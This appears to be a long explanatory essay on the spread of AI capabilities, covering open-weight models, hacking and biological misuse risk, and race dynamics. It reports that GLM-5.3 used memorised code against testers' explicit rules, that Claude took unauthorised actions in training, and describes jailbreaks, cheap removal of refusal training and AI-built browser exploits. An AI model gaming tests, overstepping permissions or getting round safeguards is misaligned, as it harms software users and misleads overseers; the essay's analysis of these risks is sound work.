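The developers estimated that such a run takes about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $22 million, excluding salaries, experiments and the smaller model. Switzerland did not pay this rent because it used its own supercomputer, Alps.

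Before post-training, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus averaged 67.5% on a set of general language tests, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Meta had released that model 13 months earlier, and even then it was not the best model. Apertus was also not a reasoning model, the kind the leading companies were selling by September 2025.

Lack of compute does not explain the difference. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with slightly less compute than Apertus used, yet K2.5 came close to GPT-5 when it appeared about five months later. K2.5 uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, so the same compute can train a much larger network. Moonshot also put far more work into reinforcement learning and may have trained on American models' answers. The Swiss team had other goals, including legal compliance and broad language coverage. Its experience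 suggests that a country can buy or build enough compute for a good model and still lack the methods and practice that a company like Moonshot has built up.

### Whether a country that copies can lead

Imitation arguably keeps a country dependent on other developers for its next model. A downloaded model works indefinitely, but its successor is available only if the developer releases it, and Beijing's discussions about foreign access show that a government may influence that decision. Developers who rely on distillation also have to wait for a better teacher model, as the Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned.

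Governments can also depend on other countries for hardware. Chips account for 83% of the public money in South Korea's new project, and an American company supplies all of them. South Korea would own the resulting model but still need foreign chips to train the next one.

Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind the American frontier on average, which gives this argument some support. But a steady lag is ambiguous evidence, because a follower could keep pace with a fast-improving leader either by copying each advance or by making many of its own.

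DeepSeek's history shows how copying can build skill. Its first general-purpose language model, released in November 2023, had 67 billion weights and largely followed the design of Meta's LLaMA. In May 2024 it released DeepSeek-V2, which used a new method called multi-head latent attention. To refer back to earlier tokens, a language model normally stores a set of numbers for each one, and in long texts these fill up a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version and computes what it needs from that. V2 needed 93% less memory for these numbers than the earlier model. Within about two years of DeepSeek's first general-purpose model, Moonshot had adopted the V2 design for Kimi K2.

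Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) presents such work as proof that Chinese progress is home-grown. It argues, largely correctly, that a company can distil answers but not an efficient network design. It also reports that developers had made more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, compared with 27,000 from Llama. But it overstates China's role by listing mixture-of-experts networks among the country's innovations. Researchers at Google and elsewhere had developed these years earlier, and DeepSeek improved them. A company that designs its own network can also still use distillation at another stage of training.

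South Korea has followed this path before, in memory chips. Samsung licensed a design from the American company Micron in 1983 and learned to manufacture it. About ten years later it was the world's largest maker of that type of memory, ahead of the American and Japanese companies it had learned from. It succeeded by investing heavily for years, even during slumps when rivals cut back. This is encouraging for Korea's AI companies, but Samsung's target was fairly predictable because each generation of memory chips mainly had to hold more data than the last.

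The national model programme has already produced some of the skills its supporters hoped for. An industry official told Nam that it had enlarged the pool of Korean AI talent. Naver, NC AI and Motif, which lost their places in the programme, are now applying what they learned to defence, shipbuilding and robotics (남, 2026, *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*). A country that ran a downloaded model unchanged would mostly miss these benefits.

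Copying seems to build the ability to innovate when engineers train models themselves and have enough computing power to test their own ideas. DeepSeek met both conditions and now leads in some methods. Chinese companies also make the best open-weight models. No country that started as a follower has yet taken the overall lead in AI, probably in large part because of the compute gap described earlier.

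## Whether wider access raises the danger of misuse

Criminals can download a released model as easily as governments and universities can. Since running a model costs far less than training it, many more people can misuse one than could have built it. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 8 bits each, they take up 320 gigabytes, half the memory of one server with eight of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

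People who want to limit the spread of such models also worry about losing control of them. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains that Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or weapons work and can shut down accounts. Z.ai also announced protections for GLM-5.3, which Baptista and Chen list as systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and anyone who downloads them can undo it with more training.

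Opponents of limits reply that defenders and researchers need the same models, and that attackers already have search engines, hacking tools and older models. Closed models are not secure either. Researchers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, tested two of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, and discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These prompts get past a model's refusals on almost any subject. Unlike developers of open models, however, xAI and Google can fix their models for every user at once.

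### Comparing what attackers and defenders gain

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford University, proposed a way to weigh these arguments in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they lack the skill to use the findings or would soon have learned them anyway. Defenders gain a lot if publication prompts more people to look for a remedy, a good remedy exists, and it quickly reaches the people at risk.

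Computer security experts generally favour publishing software flaws, usually after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply adopting this custom, because it depends on features of software that other fields lack.

| | Flaw in a web browser | Method for making a virus more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy | The maker can usually correct the code | A vaccine or drug may take years to develop, or may never work |
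| Delivery of the remedy | Automatic updates reach most users within days or weeks | Factories have to make doses and health services have to give them |
| What an attacker still needs | A way to reach victims and avoid detection | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |

An attacker needs more to carry out a biological attack than a cyberattack, but the weakness a biological attack exploits is far harder for defenders to repair. Many misuses of AI fall between these two cases. For example, fraudsters who use AI to write convincing messages exploit people's trust, which no software update can remove.

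A capable model can do some of the work that readers of a paper would need the skill to do themselves. Releasing its weights therefore weakens one of the barriers to misuse in Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, the attacker's lack of skill.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, focuses on marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what already exists. If 20% of beginners can complete a dangerous task with a search engine, and 25% can do it with a search engine and a model, the marginal risk is the 5-point increase. A study that tested only the people with the model would report 25% and greatly exaggerate the model's effect.

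Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to follow six steps: name the threat, describe the risk without open models, describe existing defences, give evidence of the risk open models add, consider how easily new defences could deal with that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. They found that research on seven kinds of misuse was mostly too weak to establish the added risk. In one worked example, on hacking, they judged in 2024 that the added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, partly because defenders could use the same tools.

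How much risk a release appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. An analyst who compares each release with the one just before it may find only a little added risk each time, even as the total keeps growing. Using the world before language models as the baseline instead attributes to the newest model everything its predecessors already made possible. The analyst therefore has to specify which tools attackers already had and on what date.

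### How good GLM-5.3 is at hacking

The obvious baseline for GLM-5.3 is the open-weight models already available in August 2026. Scores on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench give a rough comparison.

| Model | Availability | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Weights public since June 2026 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Weights public since July 2026 | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights public since August 2026 | 54.4% |
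| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected users from April 2026 | 57.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% |

The scores for GLM-5.2, K3 and Mythos Preview come from government testers, while those for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 come from Abdullahi's report on Z.ai's launch, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, so small differences mean little. But GLM-5.3's 22-point rise over K3 within about a month is large. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had aimed for this improvement, training the model on security tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 also scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

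A model can score well on known flaws partly because it remembers the code. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what the testers changed. GLM-5.3 repeatedly did this even when Irregular explicitly forbade it.

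Irregular also ran 13 simulated attacks that required many dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, although closed models had begun achieving similar results in December 2025, starting with GPT-5.2.

### Anthropic's report and its critics

On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on software without human help. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, described the two models as close in capability. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded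 that the release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious users, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

The capability finding has independent support. CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking on 17 September.

The safeguard comparison has limited value because a determined attacker with downloaded weights can train the refusals out, even if the model resists every prompt. The bypass rates mainly concern casual misuse by people who would not go to that trouble.

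Anthropic also has a financial interest in the subject, since it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. So does OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, warned within days of GLM-5.3's launch about open-weight models with advanced hacking capabilities. Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips for them. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from outsiders, but they do not make either side wrong.

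The most substantial criticism concerns how much harm has actually occurred. Critics had said that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands, and Anthropic had warned in April that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences. GLM-5.3 then made similar abilities available online. More than a month later, Lambert (2026) saw little public evidence of change, and wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that even if Mythos had leaked in April, "the world would have been more or less fine."

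The events of October made Lambert less confident. Researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab, that people called the month "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. By the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult period of adjustment.

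Neither side can prove much from October's surge in disclosed flaws. It could mean that attackers are finding more flaws, or that defenders are finding and fixing them first, and it does not show which models people used. There is earlier evidence of at least criminal interest. In June, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

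### The Firefox experiment

Epoch AI produced the clearest evidence of what GLM-5.3 makes possible. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the patch gap, the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a fix can appear in the published code before users receive the updated browser.

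KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned security patches into working attacks on all six Firefox versions tested. These were all the versions current between 17 September and 26 October. The model worked without further help after its first instructions. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who visited a malicious web page with one of these versions.

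Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, cost more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A real attacker would probably pay between $1,000 and $17,000, because they would not need the offline environment but would have to do some experimenting.

Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Google Chrome, and none worked. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open-weight models. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

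Two details complicate the case against open weights. First, the researchers used GLM-5.3 through online providers, including Z.ai, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. Keeping the weights private would therefore have prevented the misuse only if Z.ai had also monitored its customers more effectively. Second, closed models could already do similar work. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected users, had produced 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes. Anthropic's public models produced fewer, even after the company switched off their safeguards.

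A working browser attack is also only part of a crime. Lambert emphasises that the attacker still has to bring victims to the page, avoid detection and use what the attack collects. But Anthropic points out that scarce expertise used to limit writing the attack more than any other step, so making that step easier could bring in criminals who already know how to do the rest.

### What defenders gained

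Defenders often work with data they cannot send to an outside company, such as private code, network logs and reports of unfixed flaws. An open-weight model lets them examine it on their own machines. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that they then have to handle access controls and monitoring themselves. The security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for near-frontier security work.

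Advocates of open models often cite Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the French nonprofit SaferAI, called that overstated. One incident shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but is little evidence of how often defenders will have the staff and time to use one. Companies also build smaller open models for defence. The Next Web mentions Cisco's Antares, which looks for flaws in code, and Mistral's Shieldstral, which screens text and images.

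The Firefox experiment also helped defenders. The attacks on the most recent versions relied in part on a previously unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Anyone who can run GLM-5.3 can look for flaws in their own software in the same way.

The marginal benefit of GLM-5.3, like its marginal risk, depends on what it added to existing models, and defenders already had others. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a flaw that automatic testing had missed for years. GLM-5.3 added less for these organisations than for small companies, volunteer programmers and defenders in countries without access to the best closed models.

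### Both frameworks applied to GLM-5.3

Software looks like a favourable case for openness under Shevlane and Dafoe's questions, because fixes exist and companies can distribute them quickly. But publishing a fix helps defenders only if users receive it before attackers can exploit the information. Suppose Mozilla ships an update every week and publishes a fix just after one has gone out, so users wait seven days for it. If an attacker needs a month to build an attack, the fix arrives first. GLM-5.3 took between 12 and 48 hours, which would leave the attacker at least five days to use the attack. The model has therefore made the established defensive practice of publishing fixes riskier.

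Kapoor and colleagues' six steps lead to a more specific result.

| Step | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals with limited skill attack software that users have not yet updated |
| Existing risk | Skilled people could already do this, as could some closed models; open-weight models were noticeably weaker |
| Existing defences | Automatic updates, browser protections and network monitoring |
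| Evidence of added risk | Higher test scores and six successful attacks in a laboratory; no crime in the public evidence clearly traced to the model |
| Ease of new defences | Good for browsers, poor for equipment that rarely receives updates |
| Uncertainty | How many criminals use the model, and how many flaws defenders fix because of it |

The added risk in August was therefore probably real, and larger than what Kapoor and colleagues had found in 2024. Its size is unknown, because laboratory tests do not measure how many people are harmed. It also shrinks as other developers release similar models, because criminals could switch to one of those if GLM-5.3 were withdrawn.

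### Biological risk

A model can carry out a hacking attack by itself, but a biological attack also requires someone to do laboratory work. A model's good answers to biology questions are therefore weak evidence of danger unless they help people succeed in the lab.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In a randomized trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience used either the internet alone or the internet and AI models to attempt tasks that together resemble the work needed to produce a virus. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,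 with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could have been anything from a small hindrance to a considerable help. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much better ones have appeared since.

Companies had become more cautious by May 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Those safeguards filter requests, so they would not protect an open-weight model.

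Developers can instead test before release how dangerous a model could become if misused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this in August 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and to stop refusing requests. The modified model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its high-risk threshold, and at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI counted these results in favour of release. The test is a good example of measuring marginal risk, but its result depends on how hard the testers tried, and attackers can later apply better training methods to the same weights.

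In 2026, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* found that Moonshot AI's model had abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in sensitive fields, but refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological and other weapons. For less than $500 in computing, the researchers trained away nearly all its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests, with little loss of ability. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

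Since refusals are easy to remove, other researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a team from EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions filtered material about dangerous biology out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier protections.

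Filtering has limits, though. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a model that can search the web may regain much of the information its developer filtered out. Filtering also works better on small models, because large ones can infer more of the missing information from general knowledge.

Specialised biology models raise the same problem. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. In 2025, other researchers fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans and partly restored the missing ability, according to *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. On one important task the restored model did only slightly better than chance, so the exclusion still had some effect.

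Filtering training data probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking. A developer can remove much of the specialised literature on dangerous viruses and still have a useful assistant, but hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which most customers want. Abdullahi took GLM-5.3's results as a sign that general coding models can develop offensive abilities faster than expected.

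### Preparing while a capability spreads

Helen Toner of Georgetown University argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that limiting the spread of a capability becomes less workable over time, because falling costs let so many developers reach it that stopping them all would require very intrusive controls. She proposed treating the time before this happens as an adaptation buffer in which society can prepare. A government might still try to lengthen the buffer, but it should plan on the capability becoming common.

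Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion by another route in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a model usually cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones, because the same request can serve either. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a salesperson or a fraudster. Similarly, in the Firefox experiment, Epoch AI described its task as a security exercise, and Mozilla's own testers could have made an identical request. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where the harm would occur, such as in email filters, browsers and banks, an approach they call resilience. These defences work whichever model the attacker uses, and they still work when one company's safeguards fail.

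Toner's approach depends more on timing, because someone has to notice a dangerous capability when it first appears and tell defenders promptly. Work on resilience can begin without such a warning, but it is expensive, and the organisations with the weakest defences often have the least money and staff. Neither approach gives much protection if people use the available time badly.

AISI estimates that defenders have 4 to 7 months to prepare against hacking. GLM-5.3's weights appeared less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, so working with outside defenders sooner could have given them more time.

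Five months is enough to search major programs for flaws and fix many of them, as Project Glasswing did, and to change how companies publish fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to users faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, which may still be too slow. Five months is far too short to replace old hospital equipment and factory controllers that rarely receive updates. Their owners would have to disconnect them from the internet or put other protections around them, and many would first have to find out which machines they have.

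Defences against biological misuse take a long time to prepare. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines that December, which was extraordinarily fast. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days, but factories would still have to make billions of doses. A few months' warning of a new AI capability would not be enough to build those factories, so governments would need them in advance, along with systems to detect outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment, and rules requiring DNA suppliers to check what customers order.

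Open-weight models may already match the biological abilities that worried Anthropic when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In general ability, they have recently trailed the frontier by about two to seven months. If biology follows the same pattern, people could download a model as capable as Opus 4 by around the end of 2025. The evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a model released in January 2026, suggests that they could.

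## Whether diffusion speeds up the race or spreads power

The spread of AI capabilities also changes how developers behave, because a company with rivals close behind has less time for safety work than one with a long lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he mainly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought it did more good than harm in the short run but could make the arrival of very advanced AI more dangerous.

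Bostrom distinguished the control problem from the political problem. The control problem is how to make an AI system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such systems to use them for the common good. He expected openness to make the control problem harder, mainly because it removes differences between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front.

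Suppose a developer has finished a very powerful system but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. With a year's lead, the developer can do this work and stay ahead, but if its rivals are only a month behind, stopping may let a less careful one take the lead. Having more rivals makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable, even if developers would need them only until they found better ones.

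Openness may also bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. Bostrom argued that further openness would help capability research more than safety research, because researchers already publish most safety work. He considered this a weaker effect than the tighter race. He favoured openness about safety methods and a developer's goals, which lets outsiders help with safety work and monitor the developer's plans.

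### Open weights and investment

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worries that open-weight models slow progress by discouraging investment in frontier AI. His worry rests on an old economic argument, which Bostrom traces to Joseph Schumpeter, that companies invest in new ideas because they expect a period of monopoly profits.

Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on a model that earns $500 million a month until a free model of equal quality appears, and nothing after that. The developer needs six months to break even. If the free model arrives after seven months, the developer makes a $500 million profit. If it arrives after four, the developer loses $1 billion, and investors who expect that loss will not fund the next model.

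Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free substitutes pose little threat as long as customers keep paying for the best models. If customers switch, they have decided that the extra capability is not worth the price, which is ordinary competition. On this view, Ball cannot claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that open weights will end the investment needed to reach it. But both could be true, as in the example above, if a model is valuable for too short a time to recover its cost. A better objection to Ball is that closed rivals also push prices down and usually catch up sooner than open-weight models do.

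Investors have not yet behaved as Ball's argument predicts. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record and began trading on 19 November 2026, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3 four months earlier. Nobody knows how much investors would have put into AI companies without open-weight competition, so that competition may still have reduced investment somewhat.

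Bostrom concluded that economic theory could not settle whether a general rule in favour of openness would speed up progress or slow it down. People also disagree about which outcome would be better. Ball treats lower investment as a drawback, while someone who fears a race might welcome it.

### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had earlier described such a race mathematically. In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

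score = c − s

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is small.

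Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. They first assumed that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when:

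s × e / μ = 1 / n

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

At that level the second team gains nothing by taking more risks to overtake the leader. With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, or an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 cuts that chance to 40%. This is a precise version of the claim that a larger lead lets a team be safer.

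Armstrong and colleagues also worked out an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
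| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a team that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. In the last row, where skill matters little and enmity is low, teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own, so more information doesn't always do harm.

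These results concern knowledge of rivals' progress, which AI developers now get from benchmark scores and product launches. Published methods would affect the model differently, by letting more teams enter and by bringing the teams' capabilities closer together (a lower μ). Both changes usually make a disaster more likely.

Secrecy can do harm in the model too, if it makes rivals more hostile. With two teams and μ at 2, hiding their capabilities from each other lowers the risk from 42% to 33%. Halving their enmity while everything stays public lowers it to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that sharing discoveries could build trust, and warned that secrecy could hinder agreements. Secrecy can also lead rivals to assume the worst. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States sped up its own programme.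 By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than those politicians had feared.

The model is a rough guide at best. It has a single prize, and every reduction in safety adds the same amount of speed. Real developers release many AI models, and some safety work makes a product better. Nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry.

### Pauses in a close race

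In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that largely agrees with Bostrom. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the American government to support international work on ways to set the pace together.

Some companies have slowed down anyway. Heath (2026) reported that in August OpenAI had paused its largest reinforcement learning run while it studied signs of misalignment. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitored. Bostrom expected developers in a close race to avoid this kind of handicap.

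Anthropic paused some of its training environments after Claude took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company used the pause to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments where it tests models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams.

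Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

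The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this slightly too low. The effect is so small because research continued during the delay. Anthropic's staff could still test new methods and improve existing models, so the run could start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

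The estimate measures only one effect of a delay, how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic may also get six more weeks to protect its weights before it has a new model worth stealing. No public evidence yet shows how much safer the extra time has made the model.

A limit on research itself would have a larger effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Even these delays are modest, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only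 slightly worse. Amodei had hoped pacing might gain a year or two.

Companies can evidently pause for weeks with rivals close behind, so Bostrom's warning was too strong when applied to short pauses. But none of these companies stopped its research, and none has tried a pause as long as the six months in his example. The cases also don't show that a lead made the pauses possible.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives another reason for wanting to lead, which is that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, for example by attracting job candidates who care about them. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic's efforts to lead encourage its rivals to race too, and that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

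### The lead over the nearest rival

A leading company cannot judge how long it can pause for safety work from its lead over the best open-weight model, because its nearest rival usually has a closed model. People who want to give leaders time for this work often cite that lead, which was 93 days on one index in early December.

Suppose a leader expects an open-weight model to match it in 93 days and a closed rival to match it in 23, which is how long Gemini 3 Pro held the top ECI score. If the leader stops all work for six weeks while the others continue, at the end it will still be 51 days ahead of the open-weight model but will have been behind the closed rival for 19 days. A complete ban on open weights would not change the second figure much, because the rival has its own models, researchers and computers, and could learn more from the leader's papers and product launches than from open-weight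 models.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of open-weight models. The post argues that if the leading companies had learned to make AI safe by then, they could use those months to warn the public and prepare for dangerous open models. This argument is reasonable for preparation, but a six-month pause would require all the leading companies to stop at about the same time, because they share the lead.

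In November, danielms (2026) argued in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the most urgent danger lies inside the leading companies. The writer, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Current open-weight models are too weak to do this, and the companies that use them lack the computing power. The writer therefore wants governments to stop frontier development and sees no need to ban open weights.

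danielms also thinks the gap is probably widening. Interconnects predicted in March that closed models would improve in directions that open ones were unlikely to follow. Public measurements show no clear trend in the lag since 2024, but they leave out the models that companies use only internally.

The best reply is that open-weight models become more important if governments do what danielms wants. When the leaders stop, followers keep improving, and an open-weight model could catch up with them within months. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticises AI 2027 for leaving open-weight models out of its account of a slowdown, and argues that they may be much riskier during one. A pause longer than the lag between leaders and followers would have to cover the followers too. Many of them are Chinese, so such a pause would probably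 require an international agreement.

### The case against concentrated power

A developer with a long lead could use it to make AI safe, or to gain power over everyone else. Bostrom acknowledged that openness reduces the risk of the second, because a close race makes it harder for one group to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI.

Open-weight models can limit a leading developer's power even if they don't match its best model. Because nobody can withdraw them, they give people an alternative if a company raises its prices, cuts off a country or restricts what its model will discuss. Researchers can examine them for faults that the developer missed or hid. Wide access also helps protect against the harm of trusting the wrong people. A company that behaves responsibly today may have different managers or face different political pressure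 in ten years, and by then it could be too powerful for anyone to correct, which could be as hard to reverse as the release of a model's weights.

More than 200 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, made part of this case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter published by Microsoft on 24 July 2026. They admitted that modified copies of a released model are hard to trace, but argued that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If most work relied on a few closed models, a fault in one could affect a great many people at once. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

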